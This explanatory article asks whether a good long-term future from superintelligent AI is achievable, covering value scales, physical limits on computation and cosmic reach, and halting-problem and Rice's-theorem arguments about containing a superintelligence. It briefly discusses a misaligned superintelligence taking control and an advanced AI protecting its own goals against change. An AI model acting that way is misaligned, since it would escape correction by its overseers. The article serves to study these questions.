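# Whether a good long-term outcome from superintelligent AI can be achieved fully, or only approximately, within physical limits

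## What the question asks

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of systems, far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that such a machine could keep improving its own software and hardware until it far surpassed human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later explored the idea that a superintelligence designed to safeguard humanity and its values might secure a good future for as long as life can last. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Tegmark (2014) called this the friendly AI vision and thought that physics might make it harder to achieve than it looks.

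Other writers argue that no one could ever guarantee such an outcome. Some of their arguments are about the logical limits on what can be proved about one program by using another. Others are about how much computation is needed, or the physical limits on what any agent can know and do. How much these arguments weaken the hopeful view depends on how the precision a good outcome needs compares with the precision physics allows.

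### Three readings of "achievable"

We can make the claim that people could achieve a good future precise by specifying how good that future is (v) and how likely they are to achieve it (p). The probability has to cover the whole period in question, because a system that behaves well for a century and then ruins everything has failed.

The strictest reading requires p to equal 1, meaning that the outcome is certain. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) use this standard in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, where they argue that mathematics limits anyone's ability to use one AI to guarantee zero catastrophic risk from another. If v is also at its maximum, the standard becomes perfect control, which is the ability to bring about a chosen long-run outcome with certainty and in every respect that matters.

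A weaker reading requires only that p be close to 1. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a machine that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive" (quoted in Fallenstein and Soares, 2014, *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*). He was asking for a moderate probability of a good result and a much higher probability of avoiding ruin. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that designers estimate the probability of failure and make it as small as they can, because it is difficult to prove that an AI system will behave ethically.

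On the remaining reading, v is lower instead. People partly achieve a good future if they get one that is excellent in most ways and flawed in some.

Sometimes one has to choose between a small chance of total failure and a certain but partial failure. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from a research group that studies how to improve the long-term future, gives an example. In it, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone on Earth, and the chance that this happens within the century is 1%. A strong world government would cut the chance to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian rule, which would lower the value of civilisation at all later times by 5%. If the undamaged future counts as 1 and extinction as 0, refusing the world government has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting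 it has a value of 0.95, so refusing is better even though it doesn't guarantee survival.

### The ideal and the best feasible future

The answer also depends on the target the outcome is measured against. Tegmark describes the most demanding target. Ignoring quantum effects, a truly well-defined goal for the whole future would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. Tegmark doubts that this target makes sense, because there may be no well-defined end of time in physics, and particles that reached the desired arrangement early would typically not stay in it. An AI would also need to rate how good each possible arrangement is. There are more than a googolplex of them (1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros), and nearly all contain no stars, planets or people.

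Milder ideals can also conflict with physics. Someone might wish for a civilisation that lasts forever on a finite supply of energy. If this is physically impossible, a civilisation that lasts as long as its energy allows has lost nothing it could have had, and it would be odd to call the result a failure.

A more useful standard is the best feasible future, a term from Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) for a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If a well-informed forecaster sampled ten thousand futures in proportion to their likelihood and ranked them from worst to best, a best feasible future would be at about the top of the list. The sample would leave out futures that break the laws of physics, which have zero probability, and some physically possible futures that would take more luck than one chance in ten thousand. The standard is therefore lower than the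 best physically possible future, and a very lucky civilisation could exceed it.

A standard based on forecasts changes when the forecasts change. Forethought notes that around the 1920s cosmologists began to appreciate that the affectable universe, the part that something leaving Earth now could ever reach or influence, is over a billion times larger than people had thought. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, and we measure outcomes against the best feasible future, then a utopia confined to the solar system would have dropped to less than a billionth of its earlier score, even though life in it had not changed.

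### A scale of value

Forethought compares futures on a scale where a best feasible future is 1 and extinction is 0. Extinction here means that no humans remain and no morally valuable successor replaces them. Survival alone does not put a future far above 0. Forethought gives almost no value to a future in which a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from what people intended, takes control and keeps some humans alive much as people conserve giant pandas.

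A future is worth *p*, a number between 0 and 1, if it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of a best feasible future and probability 1 − *p* of extinction. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin flip between the two.

Only some moral views yield such numbers. A view has to meet four conditions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made the basis of expected utility theory:

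- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if a future lies between extinction and a best feasible future, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it is. This condition supplies the number *p*.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into two others, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

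A view on which some futures are incomparable fails the first condition and cannot be placed on the scale. Many views on which more than consequences matter can still meet all four conditions.

A mostly-great future has at least 50% of the value of a best feasible future, and a near-best future (which Forethought also calls a eutopia) has at least 90%. Crossing either threshold adds no extra value, so going from 10% to 20% is worth exactly as much as going from 45% to 55%.

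A future may be wonderful to live in and still score badly on this scale. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one else. War has ended and nature has been restored. Anyone who scores this future at 0.8 must prefer it to a gamble with a 79% chance of a best feasible future and a 21% chance of extinction. Anyone who scores it at 0.0001 must give it up for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of a best feasible future and a 99.9% chance of extinction. Forethought uses both scores to illustrate how much moral views can differ about the same world.

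Values can also fall below zero. A future is worth −1 if a coin flip between it and a best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction. On one moral view in the same illustration, the worst feasible future is worth −10,000, so a one-in-ten-thousand chance of it is enough to cancel the value of an otherwise certain best future. On such a view, judging a plan requires knowing how bad its failures would be as well as how likely it is to succeed.

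### Machines, halting and the cost of checking

The arguments from logic use a few ideas from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. In Alan Turing's original definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* follows closely, the machine has a finite number of states and works on an endless tape divided into squares that hold one symbol each. At each step, the symbol it reads and its current state determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. For example, a machine can add one to a number written as a row of strokes with two rules: on a stroke, move right; on a blank, write a stroke and stop. The rules work for a row of any length because the tape never runs out. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any other Turing machine from a description of it. Proofs about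 Turing machines therefore apply to computer programs in general, if memory is unlimited.

A real computer is a finite-state system, meaning that it has a fixed, finite memory and so can be in only finitely many states. With *M* bits of memory, it has 2<sup>*M*</sup> possible states. A three-bit counter, for example, has eight. It counts from 0 to 7 and then returns to 0.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Single cases are often easy. A program that starts at 10 and subtracts 1 until it reaches 0 will stop, but one that starts at 10 and adds 1 until it reaches 0 will not. Turing showed that no single program can answer correctly in every case. If such a checker existed, a programmer could use it inside another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and checks whether that program halts when its input is its own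 text. Contrary loops forever if the checker answers "halts" and stops if it answers "does not halt". When Contrary is run on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the checker answers, so the answer is wrong and the checker cannot exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare this to a librarian's catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel, and an author who looks up the entry and then does the reverse.

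A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single program gives the right answer in every case, and the halting problem is the standard example. The term applies only to a range of cases, never to a single case, and whether it applies depends on the range. The halting problem is easy to decide for a three-bit machine that receives no outside input and whose next state depends only on its current one. The machine has only eight possible states, so if it hasn't stopped after eight steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. The same method works in principle for any memory of known size.

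A question that a program could decide in principle may still be intractable, meaning that the program would need more time or memory than anyone could have. Melo and colleagues give the example of a neural network whose input is *L* bits long. Trying all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs would establish whether every output is acceptable, so they call the question "decidable, though intractable". At a trillion inputs per second, this takes about one second for 40 bits, but more than 10<sup>70</sup> years for 300 bits, which is fewer than forty characters of ordinary text. Other methods may be faster. Melo and colleagues mention one that divides the inputs into regions where the network behaves in a simple way and checks the regions instead.

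### Who holds which view

Some writers hold that no guarantee is possible. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input will harm humans. Their argument builds on the halting problem, and Rice's theorem extends it to nearly every question about what programs do. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, adds that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system now certified as safe will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, denies that anyone can reliably guarantee alignment, meaning that an AI system acts according to human values, across open-ended conditions of use.

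All of this concerns certainty, or a method that works for every system. Großmann grants that narrow, well-specified goals can be achieved under restricted conditions. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, but that people are confident, for all practical purposes, that it will not. They doubt that people can be as confident about a superintelligence, but say that computability theory cannot settle the matter.

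Others object that real machines are finite, so the classic theorems do not apply to them. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, argues that a universe with finite information capacity can be described without infinite sets, and that agents in it can reason with a theory free of undecidable questions. Hibbard considers inaccurate models of the world and too little memory and speed to be more serious problems. Melo and colleagues instead accept that the question is undecidable for arbitrary AI systems, and recommend building systems from proven parts that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that checking one fixed finite system may be possible in principle but still require too many resources, and that a certificate for one system does not cover the systems it later becomes.

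A system that starts out safe also has to stay safe. Some writers expect an advanced AI to protect its own goals, because a later version with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Tegmark is sceptical, because a machine that comes to understand the world better may find that its goal was never well defined. An AI told to get souls into heaven, for example, would find this if it discovered that there are no souls. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent in an abstract model can justify minor changes to itself, under certain assumptions about the outside world. For whole societies, Forethought argues that this century could bring lock-in, an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is very unlikely to change. Lock-in could preserve either good or bad values.

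The other disagreement is about value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential). One argument for it is that a civilisation that gets far enough will tend to move towards the best course by itself. Another relies on easygoing views of value, on which a wide range of futures come close to the best. If either argument is right, a partly good future would be good enough, and engineers could leave much unspecified.

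Forethought thinks that most plausible views are fussy, meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one. In one of its models, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If five factors each score 0.8, the future is worth about 0.33, which is well short of mostly great even though no single factor has gone badly wrong.

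## The ceiling that physics sets

The best feasible future has to obey the laws of physics, so those laws help determine how good it can be. Many of the known limits are limits on computation. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, explain why computation is a reasonable measure of a civilisation's prospects. Happy minds, knowledge and great deeds all require resources and information processing, so having more of both helps with nearly every goal.

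### The price of erasing a bit

A bit of memory holds 0 or 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible starting states become one, so the entropy of the memory (roughly, a measure of how many states it might be in) falls by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall, so something else must take up the difference. If the surroundings take it up as heat at temperature *T*, the energy needed is at least

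*E* = *kT* ln 2.

This is Landauer's limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. At room temperature (300 kelvin) it is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit erased. At 2.73 kelvin, the temperature of the cosmic background radiation left over from the Big Bang, it is 2.6 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules, about 110 times lower. Refrigerating a computer below the background temperature can't reduce the total energy needed any further, because the cooling takes energy too.

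In *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, Ćirković and Radujkov apply the limit to a civilisation that turns a planetary system, including its star, into usable energy. With one solar mass and perfect efficiency, it could process about 7 × 10<sup>69</sup> bits at today's background temperature.

A computer can partly avoid this limit by keeping all its intermediate results, copying out the answer and then running backwards to its starting state. This erases nothing, so in principle the calculation itself uses no energy. But the computer still has to clear memory before reusing it, and it has to correct errors, which involves erasing the record of what went wrong. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that even a civilisation at the edge of what physics allows must erase some information, and will eventually run out of energy.

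### How much the universe could have computed

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd asks how much computation all the matter in the observable universe could have done since the Big Bang. His answer relies on a quantum speed limit, the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which says that a system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The limit for one kilogram of matter, counting all its mass as energy, is about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second.

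For the universe, the energy is the density of matter ρ times *c*<sup>2</sup>, multiplied by a volume of roughly (*ct*)<sup>3</sup>, where *t* is the age of the universe. Multiplying by the time available gives

operations ≈ ρ*c*<sup>5</sup>*t*<sup>4</sup>/ħ ≈ 10<sup>120</sup>.

The number of bits a system can store is at most its maximum entropy divided by *k* ln 2. The universe's matter would reach its maximum entropy if all of it turned into radiation, which gives a limit of about 10<sup>90</sup> bits. If gravity can also store information, the limit rises to about 10<sup>120</sup> bits, the area of the cosmic horizon measured in the smallest units that quantum gravity is thought to allow. Lloyd treats the larger figure as provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity. For comparison, the same paper's deliberately high estimate for all human-made computers up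 to about 2001 is roughly 10<sup>31</sup> operations and 10<sup>21</sup> bits.

The total of 10<sup>120</sup> operations is enormous, though 400 bits of memory have more possible states than that. The total covers only the past and grows with the square of the universe's age, as more matter comes into view, so it does not cap what a future civilisation could do. It also differs from Landauer's limit, because an operation needs energy to be present but need not use it up, while an erasure does. A ceiling on future computation therefore depends on how much energy a civilisation can reach and how cold its surroundings will get.

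### The affectable universe

Distant galaxies are moving away from us because the space in between is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Cosmologists attribute this acceleration to dark energy, whose nature nobody knows. The standard model of cosmology treats dark energy as a constant property of space. On that assumption, distances between galaxies not bound together by gravity will eventually double about every 12 billion years.

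The regular doubling of cosmic distances limits how far anything can travel, even at the speed of light. On a map that keeps every galaxy at its present distance, a light beam moves at half its present speed once real distances have doubled, and at a quarter after another doubling. If distances already doubled every 12 billion years, a beam leaving today would cover about 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years and half as much in each 12 billion years as in the one before. Its total would never exceed 17.3 billion light years. Using the actual history of the expansion, Ord (2021) calculates a limit of 16.5 billion light years in *The Edges of Our Universe*.

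That distance is the present radius of the affectable universe. The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> stars, but fewer than 5% of the galaxies that telescopes could in principle see today. In coordinates that expand with space, its radius shrinks by about one light year per year, which puts about three more galaxies out of reach each year. In about 150 billion years, only the Local Group, the 55 galaxies including ours that gravity holds together, will be within our reach, and no group of galaxies will be able to affect any other.

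Anything slower than light can reach much less matter, because volume grows with the cube of distance. Ord calculates that a civilisation whose ships keep up 10% of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, ask what it would take to launch probes to every reachable galaxy. They consider only techniques that are consistent with known physics and have some precedent in nature or engineering. In their plan, machines dismantle the planet Mercury in about 31 years and build a swarm of solar collectors from it. The collectors power electromagnetic launchers that fire self-copying probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram payload and a rocket to slow it down on arrival.

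| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed | Galaxies in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 116 million |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% of light speed | 762 million |
| Antimatter | 99% of light speed | 4.13 billion |

The fusion version needs the most energy, about six hours of the Sun's output. With a 500-tonne payload instead of 30 grams, it would need 11,400 years of output, which is still short by cosmic standards. The top figure of 4.13 billion galaxies is well below Ord's 20 billion because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, and because their probes coast after launch and are gradually slowed by the expansion of space.

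The plan depends heavily on a few estimates. Hitting a speck of dust at 99% of light speed could destroy a probe, so the plan is to send forty probes to each galaxy. If large dust grains were ten times as common as assumed, getting beyond the Local Group would become difficult. Energy is a weaker objection, since the amount needed could grow a thousandfold and still be small for a civilisation that can use its star's output.

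Some matter may also be reachable but not usable. According to Ord, dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and nobody knows how to use either. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. Dropping matter into black holes would release 5.7% of its mass as energy, if anyone could build the equipment.

### What delay costs

The loss of three galaxies a year sounds like a reason to hurry. As a share of what remains, it is tiny.

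| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

These are Ord's figures, and the proportions are much the same at any speed above about 2% of the speed of light. Waiting a year reduces the number of galaxies we can reach by one part in five billion. Waiting is worthwhile if the year improves the chance of success, the speed of the ships or the quality of what people do in each galaxy by a larger proportion.

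Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Every second of delay forgoes a vast number of lives that people could have lived around other stars, but Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should still put safety before speed, because cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. On Ord's figures, the break-even delay is nearer 50 million years. Removing the 1% chance of extinction in the bioweapons example above would be worth tens of millions of years of waiting, if the waiting added no new danger.

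The argument assumes that value grows in proportion to the number of galaxies settled, and that a life counts equally whenever it happens. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now would consider delay much worse, since those people would die in the meantime. If value levels off after a few thousand galaxies, delay loses even less value.

### Whether thought can go on forever

A finite region of space holds a finite amount of usable energy, so it might seem that only a finite amount of thinking can happen there. In the nineteenth century, physicists came to expect a "heat death", a state of maximum entropy in which no further work is possible. In *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, Ćirković traces the idea to Hermann Helmholtz in 1854 and describes much of the later work on the far future as a struggle with it.

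In *Time without end* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for a mind to perform unlimited computation with finite energy. Computation takes less energy at lower temperatures, and an expanding universe keeps getting colder. Suppose a mind performs a million erasures, sleeps until its surroundings have cooled to half their temperature, and then performs another million for half the energy. If it keeps repeating this, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never exceeds 2, so twice the energy of the first million erasures would be enough for an unlimited number. The long sleeps also give the mind time to get rid of its waste heat.

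The scheme works only if the temperature can keep falling. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman criticised it in *Life, the universe, and nothing* (2000), and Ord lists them among the physicists who noted that accelerating expansion sets a minimum temperature. The cosmic horizon emits faint radiation at a temperature proportional to the rate of expansion. If dark energy is constant, that temperature settles at about 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin. The background radiation will cool to that temperature in about 1.4 trillion years, after which the surroundings will get no colder.

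In the example above, the temperature can halve only about a hundred times before it reaches the floor. From then on, each round of a million erasures uses as much energy as the one before, so any finite store of energy runs out. Ćirković and Radujkov reach the same conclusion about Dyson's plan. They add that other sources of radiation may keep the universe above its final temperature for far longer than the simple estimate, but it would still reach the floor eventually. Ord mentions a further obstacle for some plans for endless computation, which is that they need structures that grow without limit, and in an accelerating universe anything that drifts more than about 17.3 billion light years away can never come back.

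So the total amount of computation is finite, but it may be very large. At the universe's final temperature, a joule can power about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bit erasures as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues propose that a patient civilisation would gather its resources, stay dormant while the universe is warm and compute later. They suggest this as a reason why astronomers see no aliens. They estimate that the mass-energy of the Earth alone, used at the final temperature, would power more computation than that of the whole observable universe used now.

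Such a civilisation would also have to think slowly, because its own waste heat warms it. Using a fixed store of energy sixteen times more slowly only doubles the number of erasures. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation that used up all the ordinary matter in a supercluster of galaxies within 10<sup>33</sup> years would get 10<sup>80</sup> erasures. Running at a hundred-millionth of a kelvin, it would get 10<sup>93</sup>, but this would take more than 10<sup>44</sup> years. The protons in its machines may not last that long, since the paper gives 10<sup>34</sup> years as the earliest date for their decay.

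Charles Bennett, one of the founders of the physics of computation, rejected the case for waiting together with two colleagues. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that *kT* ln 2 is the price of dumping entropy into surroundings at temperature *T*. A civilisation can put the entropy somewhere else. The universe is full of things that are far from equilibrium, such as hot stars near cold planets, and any of them can absorb more disorder. Heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one can drive an engine that erases memory, until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits this can erase is

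(*S*<sub>max</sub> − *S*) / (*k* ln 2),

where *S* is the entropy of the two bodies now and *S*<sub>max</sub> is their entropy once they have evened out. The temperature of the background radiation does not appear in the formula, so there is nothing to gain by waiting.

Bennett and colleagues accept that waiting would eventually help. Once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it to a single temperature, it can exploit only the temperature difference between that matter and the colder sky, so the number of erasures it can perform grows as the sky cools. Before that stage, it can think as much as it likes without reducing what it can do later, provided it keeps its waste heat in matter it controls.

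The reply seems right about the present era, but it changes the timing of computation more than the total amount, and it leaves the temperature floor in place. It also gives a civilisation a reason to bring matter under control early, because uncontrolled stars are releasing entropy into the sky now, when discarding each unit takes more energy than it will later. Both papers treat the background radiation as a heat bath of unlimited size, and Bennett and colleagues warn that a more realistic model might overturn the conclusions of both.

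### If dark energy is not constant

The finite reach and the temperature floor both depend on how dark energy behaves over very long times. Cosmologists describe this behaviour with a number, *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. If dark energy is constant, *w* = −1, and Ord wrote in 2021 that measurements agreed with this to within about 10%.

Later measurements have made that less certain. In March 2025, the team running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported that a dark energy that changes over time fits the data better than a constant one. The preference was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which set of exploding stars the team included, below the five that physicists usually require before announcing a discovery. In these fits, *w* is above −1 today, which means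 dark energy is thinning out as space expands.

The effect on the ceilings depends on how *w* changes from here. If it stays between −1 and −⅓, the expansion keeps accelerating, though more gently, and Ord expects roughly the same result as before, with a finite number of galaxies in reach. The temperature floor would be less firm, because it depends on the rate of expansion, which would keep falling. If *w* rises above −⅓ and stays there, the acceleration ends, the limit on reachable galaxies disappears, and Dyson's scheme might work.

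Even so, Ord doubts that a civilisation would gain unlimited resources. Most matter may decay before anyone reaches it, and in a large enough universe a civilisation would eventually meet others that have claimed their own share. If *w* stayed below −1, the outcome would be far worse, because the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip", giving a civilisation a fixed deadline. The DESI fits describe the expansion so far, and a curve that matches the past few billion years is a poor guide to the next trillion. The figures for constant dark energy are therefore the best available estimate of the ceiling, though there is a real chance that the true ceiling is higher.

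### What the limits leave open

On that estimate, a good future can extend to at most about 20 billion galaxies. It can last as long as its matter and usable energy hold out. Stars will keep forming for between 1 and 100 trillion years, and a civilisation that lives on stored energy could continue long after they have all burned out. Ord calculates that travellers near light speed would reach half of the available galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion, while many stars are still shining.

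The best feasible future is subject to the same limits, so a civilisation loses value only by falling short of them. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies settled, a civilisation that launches its probes at half the speed of light gets less than 3% of what it could have had at 99%, by Armstrong and Sandberg's count.

The limits also don't determine what a civilisation does with its share. Erasing a bit takes the same energy in a happy mind as in a miserable one. If value is proportional to both the number of galaxies settled and how well people use each one, a civilisation that settles every reachable galaxy but uses each only half as well as possible loses half the value. Delay alone would cause the same loss only if the civilisation waited roughly four billion years to set out.

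## The case that no superintelligent system can be guaranteed safe

Physics limits how good a future can be, and computability theory raises the separate question of whether anyone could be certain that a superintelligence will not ruin whatever future is available. The argument that nobody could be certain starts from the halting problem and turns questions about harm into questions about halting.

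### From halting to harm

Consider a program with two instructions:

1. Run program T on input I.
2. Open the safe.

Opening the safe stands for any forbidden act. Running T has no effect outside the computer, and if T runs forever, the two-line program never reaches its second line. The program therefore does harm if and only if T halts on I.

Suppose someone had a checker that could read any program and correctly determine whether it would ever open the safe. To find out whether a program T halts on an input I, they could write the two-line program around T and I and give it to the checker. The answer "harmful" would mean that T halts, and "harmless" would mean that it doesn't. Writing the two lines requires no knowledge of what T does, so the method would work for every program and input. It would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve, so no such checker can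 exist.

Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result in 1953. Rice's theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property depends only on what a program does and not on how its code is written. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program has such a property. The theorem covers "never gives a harmful answer". Gumbau Mezquita notes that it does not cover "has at most 100 states", because that property describes the code and can be checked by counting the states.

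The proof uses the same trick. Let P be the property, and let Idle be a program that runs forever without producing anything. Assume that Idle lacks P. (If it has P, the argument works for the property of lacking P, since a checker for one would also be a checker for the other.) Some program has P; call it Sample. For any program T and input I, a programmer can write a new program that runs T on I, discards the result and then runs Sample on the new program's own input. If T halts on I, the new program gives the same results as Sample, so it has P. If T doesn't halt, the new program never produces anything, so it behaves like Idle and lacks P. A checker for P would therefore reveal whether T halts on I.

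Even a short program can be hard to prove safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It passes 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and so on. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unresolved when the paper appeared in November 2026, no such number exists. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. The safe stayed shut in tests of up to a million steps, but this does not prove that it would stay shut at the next step.

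Harm is easier to confirm than safety. If a program opens the safe after 5,000 steps, the number 5,000 is a certificate of harm, because anyone can check it by running the program for that long. Pérez-Acle shows that no system of certificates could do the same for every safe program. If one could, a person could run T on one computer while a second computer searched all possible certificates for one showing that the two-line program is safe. Eventually either T would halt or the search would find a certificate, and this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A longer list of rules would still be incomplete, because any correct rulebook of *n* bits leaves out some permissible program of about *n* bits.

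### Applying the theorem to superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to superintelligence in 2016 and published a revised version in a journal in 2021. They define a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result. R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which means it can run any program.

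The argument uses three procedures. Harm(R, D) determines whether running R on D would harm humans. It must do this without harming anyone, so it has to predict the consequences in isolation. Control(R, D) calls Harm and allows R to run only if the answer is no. HaltHarm(T, I) runs T on I and then carries out an explicit operation that harms humans. It is the two-line program above with people in place of the safe. If Harm worked on every program, it would work on HaltHarm, and its answer would reveal whether T halts. So Harm can't exist, and Control can't work without it.

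The proof that Harm can't exist is correct, but nothing in it is specific to superintelligence. It is applied to superintelligence by assuming that such a system, being arbitrarily complex, must be able to run any program, including harmful ones. An ordinary laptop can do that too, apart from its finite memory. So can a clerk with paper, pencil and eraser, as Turing pointed out in a remark that Alfonseca and colleagues quote. The theorem therefore gives the same reason to doubt the safety of a laptop as that of a superintelligence. The extra worry about superintelligence comes from how much damage it could do.

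Alfonseca and colleagues also consider formal verification, which engineers use in safety-critical tasks such as train scheduling to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. They argue that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a machine that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general programming language and the whole world as input. The theorem neither supports nor refutes this judgement about engineering.

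They illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", small Turing machines that write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before stopping. The best five-state machine known in 2021 ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had determined whether about forty others would ever stop. If five-state machines are this hard to analyze, they suggest, a superintelligence should be much harder. In 2024, however, the online Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no five-state machine runs for longer and then stops. Anyone can now find out whether a five-state machine ever stops on a blank tape by running it for 47,176,870 steps. The number of states is also a poor guide to difficulty, since a machine that moves through a million states in order and then stops is easy to understand.

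### One chosen program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* in February 2021, after popular summaries had presented the journal article as proof that nobody could design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. The response accepts the theorem but points out that it concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers work on particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

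The reply is right about the logic. Rice's theorem implies that every checker fails on at least one program, but not that all checkers fail on the same one, let alone that a well-designed superintelligence would be such a program.

A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" could still be useful. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) study such checkers in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They call a checker accurate if it is never wrong when it does answer, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. Their test program works like Contrary in the halting-problem proof, except that it also stops if the checker answers "don't know". An accurate checker can't answer "halts", because the program would then loop forever. So the program stops, and anyone who trusts the checker can prove this in a few lines, even though the checker can't give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan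 prove a similar result for harm. Extending the checker to handle the test program doesn't help, because someone can write a new test program for the extended version.

An accurate checker of this kind never approves a harmful program, though it fails to approve some safe ones. If it approved a superintelligence, those failures would not make that approval less reliable. Designers would only need to find one superintelligent system that it could approve.

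Engineers could try to make a system easier to approve by building it from parts with known properties. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, give the example of a neural network that reports how confident it is that a picture shows a cat. If its last step forces every result into the range from 0 to 1, the output will always be a valid probability. The proof needs only that step, so it holds however obscure the rest of the network is. Engineers could build infinitely many systems with proven properties from a finite set of proven parts and safe ways of combining them.

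"Between 0 and 1" is much easier to define than "does not harm humans". Melo and colleagues assume that a function for judging whether each output is acceptable already exists, and regard writing it as the main practical difficulty. A proof about code also applies to the outside world only as far as its description of the world is accurate. David Wolpert has proved separate limits on what a device inside the world can predict about it. CSER does not claim that AI systems will be predictable in practice, and regards the unintended consequences of complex programs as a great potential source of risk.

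CSER responds to the assumption that a superintelligence will run arbitrary programs by saying that designers could build one that doesn't. People can in principle carry out any program by hand, but they choose what to do for reasons. This is less reassuring when AI systems write and run their own code. Pérez-Acle considers that situation, in which a gatekeeper must decide from the code alone whether each new program may run. The gatekeeper can't judge every program correctly, but it may not need to. Pérez-Acle divides programs into those the gatekeeper must admit, those it must refuse and those it may treat either way. If every necessary task has at least one program with a checkable proof of safety, the gatekeeper can admit those programs and refuse the rest. Nobody has shown that all the tasks people would give a superintelligence have such programs.

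Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems make the impossibility view harder to dismiss because they apply to single programs. Any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove some true statements, including its own consistency. A program could search the system's proofs for a contradiction and do something harmful only if it found one. If the system is consistent, the program is safe, but the system can't prove that the program is safe.

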